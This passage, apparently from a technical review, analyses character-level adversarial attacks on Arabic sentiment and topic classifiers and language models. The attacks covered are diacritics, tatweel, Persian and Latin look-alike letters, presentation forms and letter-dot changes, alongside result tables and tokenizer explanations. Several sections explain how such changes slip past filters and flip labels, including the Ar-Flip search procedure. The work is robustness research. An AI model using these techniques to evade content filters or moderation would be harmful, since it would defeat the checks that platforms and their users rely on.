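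| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 92 | 98% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 80 | 84% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 42 | 48% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 29 | 31% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 5 | 5% |

If the attack used 115 tweets, as the published percentages suggest, MARBERT's loss comes to about six tweets. The differences between the other models are too large to be due to chance. The average drop is 49.6 points for diacritics and 49.0 for replacing letters with look-alikes, a gap too small to support Alajmi and colleagues' claim that diacritics are the most damaging of their three character-level attacks.

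AraBERT's 2% accuracy is hard to explain. To score that low with only two labels, the classifier must have switched from positive to negative and from negative to positive. If the diacritics had simply made the tweets unreadable, it would have given nearly all of them the same label and been right about half the time on a balanced sample.

One possible reason is that the attack searched for diacritics that changed the model's answer. Alajmi and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that does this, and they write that they tailored the character-level examples to each model. A program that tries several placements and keeps one that flips the label could easily push accuracy below 50%. With a tokenizer that lacks diacritics, marking a word is much like deleting it, so the program would only need to find the words that support the correct label. The tweets given to AraBERT had a perturbation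 rate of 15%, which is roughly enough for one diacritic on each word of average length, or for several on each of fewer words.

The perturbation rates partly fit this explanation. The program failed most often against MARBERT and XLM-T and added the most diacritics to their inputs (28.5% and 33%), as one would expect if it kept adding them until it succeeded or ran out of options. mBERT fits less well, because its inputs received the fewest diacritics (10%) and its label still stayed the same about half the time.

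Alternatively, the attacked sample may have been unbalanced. If AraBERT labeled every unreadable tweet negative, for example, and nearly all the attacked tweets were positive, it would also score about 2%. The paper reports balanced classes for the dataset, but not for the attacked subset. A count of errors by class would show whether this explanation is correct.

In either case, the figures are closer to a worst case, and they do not predict how AraBERT would perform if people began writing ordinary diacritics in their tweets.

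### Why MARBERT held up

Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT is robust to the look-alike attack because its developers trained it on varied, noisy tweets in many dialects. They do not explain its robustness to diacritics, and the same explanation does not work there. MARBERT's developers removed diacritics from its training text, so the model had no chance to learn them. CAMeLBERT-Mix also learned from dialectal text, as well as classical Arabic, but it fell to 15%. XLM-T, which also learned from tweets, fell to 65%.

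The accent stripping in MARBERT's tokenizer is a better explanation. In the BERT code that nishio reproduces in *Why Google Bert's tokenizer can get muddled sounds*, the accent-stripping function deletes every character in the Unicode class "nonspacing mark", which includes all nine ordinary Arabic diacritics.

The setting that strips diacritics is easy to overlook, because it follows the lowercasing setting unless a developer overrides it, and Arabic has no capital letters. The source code of Hugging Face's BertTokenizer turns lowercasing on by default, so a model loaded without a settings file may receive text stripped of its diacritics, with no warning to the user.

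AraBERT's tokenizer keeps diacritics, as CAMeLBERT's does. AUB MIND Lab's *bert-base-arabertv02 / tokenizer_config.json* turns lowercasing off for version 0.2, and so does a copy of the version 1 file on Hugging Face. Alajmi and colleagues do not say whether they used the cased mBERT, which also keeps diacritics, or the uncased one, which removes them. The fall to 45% suggests they used the cased version. Geotrend's *bert-base-ar-cased / tokenizer_config.json*, for what appears to be an Arabic-only reduction of cased mBERT, also has lowercasing off. XLM-T inherits a SentencePiece tokenizer from XLM-R, so BERT's lowercasing setting does not apply to it.

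If a diacritic reaches the tokenizer, whether the vocabulary has an entry for it depends on the text used to build that vocabulary. mBERT was trained on raw text, according to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, and the raw text of Arabic Wikipedia includes some diacritics. CAMeLBERT's developers removed diacritics from the training text first, and *Do Diacritics Matter?* says AraBERT's developers did the same.

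| Model | Tokenizer deletes diacritics | Diacritics in the text behind the vocabulary | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | yes | no | 94% |
| XLM-T | probably not | probably some | 65% |
| mBERT, cased | no | some | 45% |
| CAMeLBERT | no | no | 15% |
| AraBERT | no | no | 2% |

This pattern is expected from how the models process diacritics. MARBERT does not receive them. XLM-T and mBERT probably split the words into fragments that still contain the original letters. CAMeLBERT and AraBERT receive a diacritic that is not in their vocabulary and probably discard the whole word.

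The look-alike attack produced the same ranking, with accuracies of 86%, 73%, 48%, 17% and 0% in table order. Accent stripping cannot undo replacing one ordinary letter with another, so something else must also separate these models. It could be the training data, as Alajmi and colleagues propose, or the way their program searched for successful changes. The tokenizer settings provide a clear mechanism for MARBERT's resistance to diacritics, but they may not explain all of the differences among the other four models.

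To check whether the tokenizer was protecting MARBERT, a tester could load the model with accent stripping turned off and repeat the attack. If it was, accuracy should fall a long way, perhaps as far as AraBERT's.

These settings were also far from normal use. When Inoue and colleagues fine-tuned CAMeLBERT for sentiment, they removed the diacritics from every tweet. CAMeLBERT's 15% accuracy and AraBERT's 2% were both measured without the cleaning that each model's developers applied. Stripping diacritics discards information, though, so it may not be right for everyone.

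### Nine language models

Inoue and colleagues instead tested nine general language models on multiple-choice questions. Five specialize in Arabic (AceGPT-v2, ALLaM, Fanar, Jais and Jais 2), three are multilingual models with public parameters (Aya-Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3), and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-4o. None was trained for the task. The instructions were in English, and the answer options were lettered.

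The questions came from three existing benchmarks. ArabicMMLU has 14,455 questions, mostly from school exams. ArabCulture has 3,482 on everyday life in 13 Arab countries, and AraTrust has 522 that test whether a model is trustworthy. The researchers prepared three versions of each question: one with all diacritics removed, one with the original diacritics, and one with a full set from an automatic diacritizer. They also changed the diacritics in the answer options.

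They measured tokens per word on a separate collection that was already available in fully diacritized form. The accuracies in the table are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens per word, no diacritics | Tokens per word, full | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-v2 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 53.8% | 53.9% | 46.4% |
| ALLaM | 1.4 | 4.0 | 63.5% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
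| Fanar | 2.4 | 6.7 | 65.1% | 65.2% | 58.6% |
| Jais | 1.9 | 9.3 | 59.8% | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Jais 2 | 1.9 | 10.1 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 50.4% |
| Aya-Expanse | 2.2 | 7.8 | 59.8% | 59.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 58.3% | 58.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 60.9% | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.3 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Average | – | – | 62.7% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Removing the original diacritics made almost no difference to accuracy. McNemar's test found a significant change in only five of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark, and none of those changes exceeded 0.4 points. This is partly because only about 17% of the questions had any diacritics to remove. Among those questions alone, average accuracy was still only slightly lower without diacritics (67.0%) than with the originals (67.4%).

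The full set of diacritics lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 54.7% on ArabicMMLU and from 81.9% to 72.0% on AraTrust. It fell only from 43.4% to 41.8% on ArabCulture, but this is weak evidence of robustness because most of the models were already close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

GPT-4o lost just 0.7 points. Its score fell by 1.4 on ArabicMMLU and 1.1 on ArabCulture, both significant drops, and did not fall on AraTrust. The researchers had GPT-4o write its answer as a letter, while for the other eight models they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a newer family of Arabic models, argues that such probabilities do not reflect how people use modern reasoning models. This objection matters less for classifiers, since they also pick the most probable of a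 few fixed labels.

*Jais 3* also reports faulty questions in two of these benchmarks. One item in ArabicMMLU gives 15 as the correct number of NATO members, though there are now 32, and one in ArabCulture has three equally plausible answers. An audit with three AI judges removed 5.3% of the items across 15 benchmark sets. Faulty questions lower every model's score, but they appear in all three versions, so they should have little effect on the score differences between versions.

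### Tokens and accuracy

Jais 2, which has only five vocabulary entries containing a diacritic, went from 1.9 tokens per word to 10.1. Llama 3.1, which has 77, went from 2.6 to 5.8. The plain and fully marked versions of a word also share few tokens. On a scale from 0 (no tokens in common) to 1 (identical sets), their average overlap ranged from 0.01 for ALLaM to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 and AceGPT-v2.

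Words with their original diacritics fell in between, averaging 4.2 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 5.5 for Jais 2. These figures do not apply to ordinary text, because nearly every word in this collection must have had at least one diacritic. Jais 2 split only 0.1% of the words into the same number of tokens with and without their original diacritics. In a newspaper, fewer than 2% of words have any, so diacritics would hardly raise the average number of tokens per word.

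More tokens did not reliably mean lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 and AceGPT-v2 have identical token counts, but Llama lost 12.4 points and AceGPT-v2 lost 7.5. Jais 2 split words into more tokens than Jais but lost half as much accuracy. Qwen3 went up to 7.8 tokens per word and lost only 3.0 points. Across the nine models, the correlation between the increase in tokens per word and the loss of accuracy is about 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) found something similar in a test of Arabic word formation, where GPT-4 split Arabic into more tokens than any other model but still had the second-highest score.

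This makes sense if a capable model can reassemble a word from small pieces. The letters and diacritics, in the right order, contain all the information in the plain word, provided that none of them becomes an unknown token. Whether a model has learned to use this information probably depends on its size and on how much diacritized text it was trained on. A model's internal vectors for the plain and fully diacritized versions of a word differ in the first layer and become nearly identical by the middle layers. But Inoue and colleagues point out that the vectors of unrelated words also converge there, so the similarity does not show that the model has recognized the word.

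Keeping diacritics in a tokenizer's training text may help only a little. *AraToken* (2025) describes tokenizers trained on Arabic with diacritics either kept or dropped, then pruned of any token covering less than 0.01% of the text. The common vowel marks would survive this pruning as separate tokens, but most words with their diacritics attached would be too rare.

### Errors from the automatic diacritizer

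The fully marked questions also contained wrong diacritics. The diacritizer gets 88.9% of words right, so about one word in nine has at least one error. If errors were independent, only 31% of ten-word sentences would be free of them (0.889^10). The 6.6-point loss therefore combines the effects of correct and wrong diacritics, which Inoue and colleagues list as a limitation. Correct diacritics alone would probably have done less harm, but these data don't show how much less.

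GPT-4o lost 0.7 points on text with the same diacritic mistakes, so they cannot have affected it much. For the smaller models, a tester could separate the effect of the mistakes from the effect of the diacritics themselves by having a person correct the diacritics in a few hundred questions and running the models on both versions.

Even correct diacritics are difficult to produce for dialectal text. *SHAMS* (2026), a pronunciation benchmark for Levantine Arabic, compared seven systems on 1,300 utterances. The three designed for MSA got between 24.4% and 27.4% of the diacritics wrong, largely because they added endings that Levantine speakers do not pronounce. Levanti, a system for Levantine, had the lowest error rate at 7.8%, though it had also produced some of the reference answers. A tester who runs an MSA diacritizer over dialectal tweets therefore adds many wrong diacritics, even if the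 test is described as adding correct ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

The reported effects of diacritics on Arabic classifiers range from minor to severe because the studies differ in several ways.

The most important difference between the two studies may be how they chose the diacritics. Inoue and colleagues used a program designed to produce correct diacritics, regardless of how the tested model would respond. Alajmi and colleagues set out to deceive the model and appear to have kept the changes that worked. Searching for the worst case would lower accuracy even if both teams had tested the same model.

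The models differ just as much. Alajmi's team fine-tuned small models that learned about sentiment only from plain spellings. The nine language models are far larger, and their developers trained them on very broad collections of text, which for Arabic will have included poetry and religious writing with diacritics. These larger models also split unfamiliar characters into bytes, so an unfamiliar diacritic never makes them lose a whole word.

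The differences between models within each study support the view that the model matters. Alajmi's team got a drop of 92 points with one classifier and 5 with another, and the language models lost between 0.7 and 12.5 points on the same questions. But neither study changed one factor at a time. A tester could do so by giving AraBERT the same tweets with correct diacritics, with random ones and with ones chosen to deceive it, each time with and without the recommended cleaning. If correct diacritics alone cut its score to about 50%, the vocabulary would be the main cause, whereas if the score stayed near 94% until the diacritics were chosen to deceive it, the main cause would be the attack.

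For the same reasons, a good result for a language model does not carry over to a fine-tuned classifier. This includes classifiers that companies built recently, because many Arabic classifiers in use are still small BERT models.

### Models newer than GPT-4o

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the strongest models are now several generations ahead. Most tests of newer models on diacritics measure related skills rather than whether adding diacritics changes the label a model assigns.

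The closest test is in *When Similar Means Different* (2026), which examines how language models handle related words in Arabic and Hebrew. Adding diacritics raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.7 points when it identified such words, but lowered it by 29.9 points when it worked out their meanings. GPT-4o's steadiness on exam questions evidently does not extend to every task. The paper also reports that GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemma 4 lost more than 40 points in several settings, but these include phonetic transcription and Latin letters, which generally hurt performance, while the effect of diacritics varied by task. The figure therefore does not measure how newer models cope with diacritics.

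*SHAMS* tested how well newer models add diacritics to Levantine utterances, and found error rates of 11.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 15.0% for GPT 5.5 and 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. All three did better than the specialized MSA systems, so they handle diacritics fairly well, even in a dialect that people rarely write with them. *Jais 3* introduces a benchmark for the same skill in Arabic generally. A model that can add diacritics to a word can presumably also read them, but only a direct test would show whether it gives a post the same label with and without them.

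Developers have also begun to design small models with diacritics in mind. One is ACRPS's *NeoAraBERT*, a BERT-style encoder whose tokenizer takes account of them. It scored 94.8% on a diacritics task in MSA, compared with 89.1% for AraBERT version 2 and 84.5% for MARBERT version 2. CAMeLBERT-Mix scored 94.4% on the same task, but it is one of the two models whose performance collapsed when Alajmi and colleagues added diacritics to tweets.

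## Inserting tatweel and substituting alternative letter forms

A single tatweel only makes a word slightly wider, and a letter from the Persian alphabet can look identical to its Arabic counterpart, so both changes can be harder to spot than an added diacritic. They rarely interfere with reading, but they change the underlying code points.

### Where a tatweel can stand

A tatweel cannot follow any of the six common letters that do not join to the next one (ا د ذ ر ز و). The word مكتبة (*maktaba*, "library") has four possible places for a tatweel, one between each pair of adjacent letters. وزارة (*wizāra*, "ministry") also has five letters but no possible place, because its first four letters are all non-joiners. A tatweel also looks wrong between lam and alef, even though lam joins to the next letter. Fonts draw the pair as one combined shape, لا, and the tatweel breaks it up into لـا.

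Typesetters follow stricter rules, which vary with the style of script. Hosny writes in *The Kashida question* that the *ruqaa* style allows no stretching and that *diwani* allows it only after very few letters. He has written software that finds the permitted places in a word and ranks them. A tester who wants text that resembles print could use something similar, but a person trying to get past a filter has no reason to follow these rules.

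*Design of Arabic Diacritical Marks* (2011) lists uses of the tatweel besides layout, such as making room for diacritics and adding emphasis, where the long stroke stands for a drawn-out sound. A reader may therefore find جمـــيل (*jamīl*, "beautiful") a little more enthusiastic than جميل. This could change the correct label on a five-point scale, though it hardly matters if the only labels are positive and negative. Most descriptions still treat the tatweel as pure layout. The review *Arabic Text Watermarking* (2015), for example, describes it as adjusting a text without changing the content.

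### Matching and tokenization

A filter that searches for مكتبة will not find مكتـبة, because the added tatweel makes it a different string. Listing every variant in the filter is impractical, since allowing zero to three tatweels in each of the word's four gaps between letters gives 4⁴ = 256 spellings. Deleting the tatweel character (U+0640) restores the original spelling in every case.

Unicode classes the tatweel as a "modifier letter", not as punctuation, so a BERT tokenizer does not split a word at that character. If the WordPiece vocabulary has no entry for the tatweel, WordPiece discards the entire word.

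*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a comparison of how published tokenizers split the Turkish word *ineğin*, "the cow's". mBERT's WordPiece tokenizer returned a single unknown token. Llama 3.2's tokenizer, which falls back on bytes, returned *ine*, two byte pieces for *ğ*, and *in*, so most of the word stayed intact. A tatweel without a vocabulary entry should have the same two outcomes.

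As with diacritics, CAMeLBERT's vocabulary probably has no entry for the tatweel, so without the recommended cleaning the model is likely to lose any word that contains one. mBERT's vocabulary may well have an entry, so mBERT may only split the word.

### Why Unicode normalization leaves the tatweel in place

Two standard cleaning steps look as if they should remove a tatweel, but neither does.

MARBERT's accent stripping removes diacritics but not tatweel, because tatweel is not a nonspacing mark. Its good result on diacritics therefore does not show that it can handle words stretched with tatweel.

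The other step is NFKC, a Unicode normalization form that replaces special-purpose variants of a character with the ordinary version, such as a circled digit with a plain one. NFKC leaves ordinary tatweels in place because the tatweel is not a variant of another character, so *AraToken* applies NFKC first and then uses a separate rule to delete tatweels. The Unicode Consortium's character chart also includes a single character, U+FE71, for a tatweel carrying the *-an* mark, and NFKC adds an ordinary tatweel to the text when it splits this character into a tatweel followed by the mark.

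### How little evidence isolates the tatweel

No published experiment seems to measure how an Arabic classifier's labels change when tatweels are the only alteration. Alajmi and colleagues ran three character-level attacks, none of which used tatweels. Alshahrani and Alshahrani altered letters, diacritics and punctuation. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Learning for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection in Arabic* (Alshahrani and Aksoy, 2025) replaced, deleted and swapped letters and inserted spaces but not tatweels. *What the Query Remembers* removed tatweels and diacritics from poetry together, so its large gains in search could come almost entirely from removing the diacritics.

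The closest measurement comes from Persian, which uses the Arabic script. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, then tested them on 40 easy multiple-choice questions and on versions that native speakers had altered. When the speakers inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, the models lost an average of 24% of their original accuracy. The loss ranged from 9% for the model with mBERT's tokenizer to 38% for the one with Qwen-3's. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM both normalize or remove such characters, but the model with XGLM's still lost 19%.

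These figures are only a rough guide to the tatweel. With 40 base questions, a few answers make a large difference. Persian spelling also uses one zero-width character to stop two letters from joining, so a misplaced one can visibly split a word.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. A tester could insert one tatweel into the most important word of each text, then into every word that can take one, and run the classifier on both versions with and without the developers' cleaning script. If the script deletes tatweels, the labels should not change when it is used. The runs without cleaning would show whether the model's vocabulary can handle words that contain tatweels.

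### Repeated letters

Writers on social media also stretch words by repeating a letter, as in جميييل, roughly "beautiiiful". Some papers call this elongation too, so it can be confused with the tatweel (U+0640). Alshahrani and Aksoy say their preprocessing removes "character elongation", giving the example راااائع (*rāʾiʿ*, "wonderful") with extra alefs. Deleting U+0640 would leave that word unchanged, and a script that collapses repeated letters may not remove the tatweel. A tatweel also cannot follow the alef in *rāʾiʿ*, though a writer can repeat the alef itself.

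Repetition differs from the tatweel in two ways. The vocabulary almost certainly contains the extra letters, so the word is more likely to split into fragments than to become an unknown token. Repetition is also a clearer sign of feeling. In a sentiment test, جميييل may deserve a stronger label than جميل, and a script that reduces both to the same string loses that difference. Collapsing every repeated letter also damages correctly spelled words such as ممتع (*mumtiʿ*, "enjoyable"), which begins with two *m*s.

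Altıntaş and colleagues tested the effect of repeating letters for emphasis, but only in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 21% of its original value, ranging from 8% with XGLM's tokenizer to 36% with Qwen-3's. Tweets contain many such spellings, so a model trained on them, such as MARBERT or XLM-T, may do better.

### Hamza, final ya and ta marbuta

Alternative letter forms are less uniform. Some are everyday writing habits, some are mistakes, and some are foreign letters that look like the Arabic ones.

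| Change | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hamza dropped from alef | أخبار → اخبار "news" | formally an error, but a very common habit |
| Hamza added to a plain alef | الصديق → ألصديق "the friend" | spelling error |
| Hamza on a different carrier | مسؤول → مسئول "official" | both spellings in use, depending on region |
| Final ya written as alif maqsura | في → فى "in" | common habit in Egypt, an error elsewhere |
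| Ta marbuta written as ha | مدرسة → مدرسه "school" | formally an error, but common in informal writing |
| Persian kaf for Arabic kaf | كتاب → کتاب "book" | different character that looks the same here |
| Persian ya for Arabic ya | بيت → بیت "house" | different character that looks the same here |
| Urdu ha for Arabic ha | وجه → وجہ "face" | different character, very similar at the end of a word |
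| Presentation forms | جبل → ﺟﺒﻞ "mountain" | different code points for the same letters |

The letters that can carry a hamza are alef, waw and ya, according to the reference site r12a. Ta marbuta (ة) is the usual feminine ending, and alif maqsura (ى) is a final long *a* that looks like a ya without its dots.

Everyday letter substitutions can turn one word into another. When ha replaces the final ta marbuta, مكتبة ("library") becomes مكتبه, which also means "his office". Adding dots to the last letter of على (*ʿalā*, "on") gives علي, the name *ʿAlī*. *Jais 3* describes an Arabic prompt that asks for traffic data in the *al-riyāḍa* area. An extra ta marbuta had probably turned the city of Riyadh (*al-riyāḍ*) into the word for "sport". Context usually makes the intended word clear, but it may not in a short post.

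The table shows Alshahrani and Alshahrani's results for two of these habits, as the share of 250 texts whose label changed. The last column also covers removing diacritics and punctuation.

| Classifier | Ta marbuta to ha | Alef forms to plain alef | All changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, sentiment | 6.4% | 0% | 8.0% |
| CAMeLBERT dialectal, sentiment | 6.0% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| CAMeLBERT Mix, sentiment | 6.0% | 5.6% | 14.8% |
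| MARBERT, dialect | 47.6% | 0% | 52.0% |
| CAMeLBERT Mix, dialect | 64.8% | 60.8% | 85.2% |
| CAMeLBERT MSA, dialect | 42.8% | 28.0% | 60.4% |

MARBERT's zeros come from its tokenizer, which deletes the hamza. It leaves ta marbuta alone, because the dots are part of that letter.

Each habit alone changed the sentiment label of at most 19 texts in 250, as one would expect of spellings that are common in the posts the models learned from. But the effects accumulate, and a careless writer's post could easily contain several of these habits. The test also covered only changes from formal to informal spelling. Adding a hamza where none belongs produces a rarer string and might do more damage. Alajmi and colleagues' "phonetic" example does add one, in ألصديق, but it also changes another word, so the hamza's effect cannot be isolated.

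### Persian and Urdu look-alikes

The Persian kaf (ک, U+06A9) looks like the Arabic one (ك, U+0643) at the beginning and in the middle of a word, but slightly different at the end. The Persian ya (ی, U+06CC) has two dots at the beginning and in the middle but none at the end. r12a notes that some characters in the script have dots only in certain contexts. A Persian ya looks the same as an Arabic one in بیت, but at the end of كرسي (*kursī*, "chair") it looks like an alif maqsura. An attacker who wants the substitution to be undetectable by eye would use these letters only where they look the same as the Arabic ones.

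People also type look-alike letters by accident when their keyboard is set to the wrong language. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the reverse case, Persian questions typed on an Arabic keyboard. On average, models lost 43% of their original accuracy, and every model lost at least a quarter. This is probably more than the look-alikes alone would cause, because an Arabic keyboard usually lacks four Persian letters, including *p* and *g*, and the typist has to replace them with letters that look different.

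Alajmi and colleagues' "visual" attack swaps Arabic letters that differ by a dot. A careful reader can see the change, so the attack does not fill the gap for Arabic.

### Presentation forms

The letter jim (ج) has four presentation forms, which the Unicode Consortium's chart maps to the ordinary letter. If someone replaces every letter of جبل with the right presentation form, the result looks the same but shares no code points with the original.

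Presentation forms can also appear in text that nobody has tampered with. Noqta (2026), a company, warns in a guide to Arabic search that text extracted from PDF files often contains these forms, which display correctly but do not match the standard letters in exact comparisons. A classifier that handles scanned reports or newspaper archives could receive such text every day.

NFKC normalization solves this problem, but of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined, only XGLM's applies it. Ten apply no Unicode normalization, and the other three use types that leave presentation forms unchanged. XLM-T's tokenizer, inherited from XLM-R, may include a step similar to NFKC.

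The results for XGLM show that NFKC helps with some character substitutions but not others. On English questions written in decorative Unicode characters, XGLM lost 11% of its accuracy, while the other thirteen models lost between 51% and 61%. On Persian typed with an Arabic keyboard, it lost 41%, about as much as the average model. NFKC merges characters that the Unicode standard lists as variants of each other, but it doesn't merge the Arabic and Persian kafs because the standard treats them as separate letters.

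NFKC also converts U+FE70, the stand-alone form of the *-an* diacritic, into a space followed by the diacritic. In the middle of a word, that space would split the word in two.

### One word in two Arabic tokenizers

The published rules of two Arabic tokenizers, AraToken in its standard configuration and ArabicMorphTokenizer (code on Hugging Face), show which of these changes remain when the tokenizer starts splitting a word into pieces. The table shows what each tokenizer's rules do to أغنية (*ughniya*, "song") before that point. Two spellings that have become the same string by then will produce the same pieces.

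| Spelling | After AraToken's rules | After ArabicMorphTokenizer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: أغنية | اغنية | اغنيه |
| With tatweel: أغنيـة | اغنية | اغنيه |
| With final ha: أغنيه | اغنيه | اغنيه |
| With Persian ya: أغنیة | اغنیة | اغنیه |
| In presentation forms: ﺃﻏﻨﻴﺔ | اغنية | ﺃﻏﻨﻴﺔ |

AraToken and ArabicMorphTokenizer both remove the tatweel. Replacing ta marbuta with a final ha affects only AraToken, which keeps the two letters distinct. Both tokenizers leave the Persian ya unchanged, so the word may split differently from the standard spelling, even though the two look identical in the table. Only ArabicMorphTokenizer fails to normalize the presentation forms, unless its separate settings file adds a normalization step that does not appear in the code.

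The second column assumes that the user has switched off ArabicMorphTokenizer's stemmer, which separates prefixes and suffixes from words. By default, the stemmer runs before the cleaning rules, so it receives words with their tatweel still in place. The tatweel could then cause stemming errors even though it never reaches the vocabulary.

### Look-alike Latin letters in Maghrebi Arabizi

The best-known result on look-alike characters in Arabic sentiment analysis concerns Arabizi, the Latin letters and digits in which many North Africans write their dialects. In *Homograph Attacks on Maghreb Sentiment Analyzers*, Qachfar and Verma (2024) replaced 90% of the Latin characters in such texts with homographs, which look the same but have different code points, such as a Cyrillic *а* for a Latin *a*. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary text and altered only the test set.

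They report the F1-score, which combines precision and recall for each label. Precision (P) is the share of texts given the label that belong to that class, and recall (R) is the share of texts in that class that are given the label. F1 is 2PR/(P + R).

| Dataset | Model | Script | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUNIZI (Tunisian) | TunBERT | Latin | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| MDMD, Latin part (Moroccan) | DarijaBERT-arabizi | Latin | 0.75 | 0.30 |
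| TUNIZI and TSAC (Tunisian) | TunBERT | mixed | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| AlgD (Algerian) | DziriBERT | mixed | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| MDMD (Moroccan) | DarijaBERT-mix | mixed | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The mixed datasets lost less because the attack did not touch words in Arabic script.

TunBERT's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.33 almost certainly because the homographs made the comments unreadable to the model, rather than reversing their apparent sentiment, and it gave them all the same label. TUNIZI has two labels of equal size. A classifier that gives every text the same label has a recall of 1 for that label and 0 for the other, a precision of 0.5 and 0, and an F1 of 0.67 and 0. The averages are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.33, exactly the recall, precision and F1 that Qachfar and Verma report after the attack.

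An attack on 90% of the characters changes almost every word. If each letter has a 10% chance of being left alone, a five-letter word stays intact about once in 100,000 times. The study therefore tests models on almost unreadable text, and a few homographs in one important word might have a much smaller effect. In Altıntaş and colleagues' English questions, where people introduced the homographs by hand, the average loss was only 11%. Qachfar and Verma also didn't replace any Arabic letters, so their figures don't measure how much a Persian kaf or ya would harm a classifier that reads Arabic script.

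## Changing or removing the dots on letters

Changing the dots alters a word's appearance, so readers have to work out what the writer meant, whereas using a Persian kaf or a presentation form can leave the word looking unchanged. An attacker can swap one ordinary letter for another with different dots, such as ت (*t*) for ب (*b*), or remove the dots from the whole text. Swapping produces only letters that every Arabic vocabulary contains, but undotting also produces shapes that modern Arabic does not use and most vocabularies lack.

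### The shapes that remain without dots

Fifteen of the 28 Arabic letters have dots. The table shows each one's shape without dots and the letters that shape could represent.

| Dotted letter | Without dots | Status of the result | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ج خ | ح | ordinary letter | *ḥ*, *j*, *kh* |
| ذ | د | ordinary letter | *d*, *dh* |
| ز | ر | ordinary letter | *r*, *z* |
| ش | س | ordinary letter | *s*, *sh* |
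| ض | ص | ordinary letter | *ṣ*, *ḍ* |
| ظ | ط | ordinary letter | *ṭ*, *ẓ* |
| غ | ع | ordinary letter | *ʿ*, *gh* |
| ي at the end of a word | ى | ordinary letter | *y*, long *a* |
| ب ت ث | ٮ (U+066E) | archaic | *b*, *t*, *th*, and before the end of a word also *n*, *y* |
| ن at the end of a word | ں (U+06BA) | Urdu letter | *n* |
| ف | ڡ (U+06A1) | archaic | *f*, and before the end of a word also *q* |
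| ق at the end of a word | ٯ (U+066F) | archaic | *q* |

Without their dots, *n* and *y* have the same shape as ٮ before the end of a word, and *q* has the same shape as ڡ. Multilingual models such as mBERT and XLM-T probably have ں in their vocabularies because it is a common letter in Urdu, but an Arabic-only model may not.

Readers can tell that an archaic letter shape is missing its dots, but not that an ordinary letter is, though in a fully undotted post they soon learn to doubt every letter. The word خبز (*khubz*, "bread") becomes حٮر. Its first letter has three possible readings, its second five and its third two, which makes 30 possible spellings. At least five are common words: "bread", "news" (خبر), "ink" (حبر), "algebra" (جبر) and "good" (خير). Rom and Bar give similar pairs, such as *ḥubūb* "cereal" and *janūb* "south".

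Most words are less ambiguous than this. Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani (2026), in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness*, counted the distinct words in 177 million words of Arabic Wikipedia. Removing the dots reduced the count from 1,751,650 to 1,335,665, or by 24%. They also calculated the entropy of the words, which measures in bits how hard it is to guess a word drawn at random from the text. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Because each dotted word has only one undotted form, the difference between the two entropies is the uncertainty that remains when a reader sees the undotted word:

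H(dotted | undotted) = H(dotted) − H(undotted) = 13.17 − 12.93 = 0.24 bits

This is about as uncertain as a two-way guess that is right 96% of the time, even before the reader uses the rest of the sentence. The merged words must therefore mostly be rare or come from pairs in which one word is far more common than the other.

The figure may be too low for a human reader of social media, because Wikipedia is in MSA and dialect spelling varies more. Alomari and colleagues' table also gives *n* a single undotted shape, with no separate entry for the middle of a word. If they applied the table as printed, their undotted text still distinguished *n* from *b* in places where a reader would see the same shape.

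### One wrong letter in one word: Ar-Flip

Alshemali and Kalita based their attack, Ar-Flip, on the spelling mistakes of people learning Arabic as a foreign language, who often confuse letters that look alike. They sorted such letters into 13 groups. The largest is ب ت ث ن ي, and another is ج ح خ. In ten of the groups, the letters differ only in their dots, at least in the middle of a word. The other three include letters that differ in hamza and the pair ك (*k*) and ل (*l*), so Ar-Flip is mostly, but not entirely, a dot attack.

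It works in four steps:

1. The program finds the most important word by replace-one scoring, with a random misspelling of each word serving as the unknown token.
2. It lists every version of that word in which one letter has become another member of its group.
3. It discards any version that appears in either of two collections of real Arabic words.
4. It puts each remaining version into the text, queries the model, and keeps the one that lowers confidence in the correct label the most.

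In ممتع (*mumtiʿ*, "enjoyable"), the two *m*s have no look-alikes, the *t* has four and the *ʿ* has one, so there are five candidates. The program chose مميع, and the model's rating of the review fell from 3 to 1 on a four-point scale. The average review has 60 words, so an attack takes about 61 queries to find the word and a few more to choose the letter.

A second version, Ar-Flip2, changes two letters of the chosen word. The success rates below are for the one-letter attack and are accurate only if it never corrected a wrong label.

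| Task | Model | Accuracy before | One letter | Two letters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Bi-LSTM | 80.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Book reviews | CNN | 82.0% | 61.1% | 56.4% | 25% |
| News topics | BERT | 90.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 25% |
| News topics | XLNet | 92.1% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 19% |

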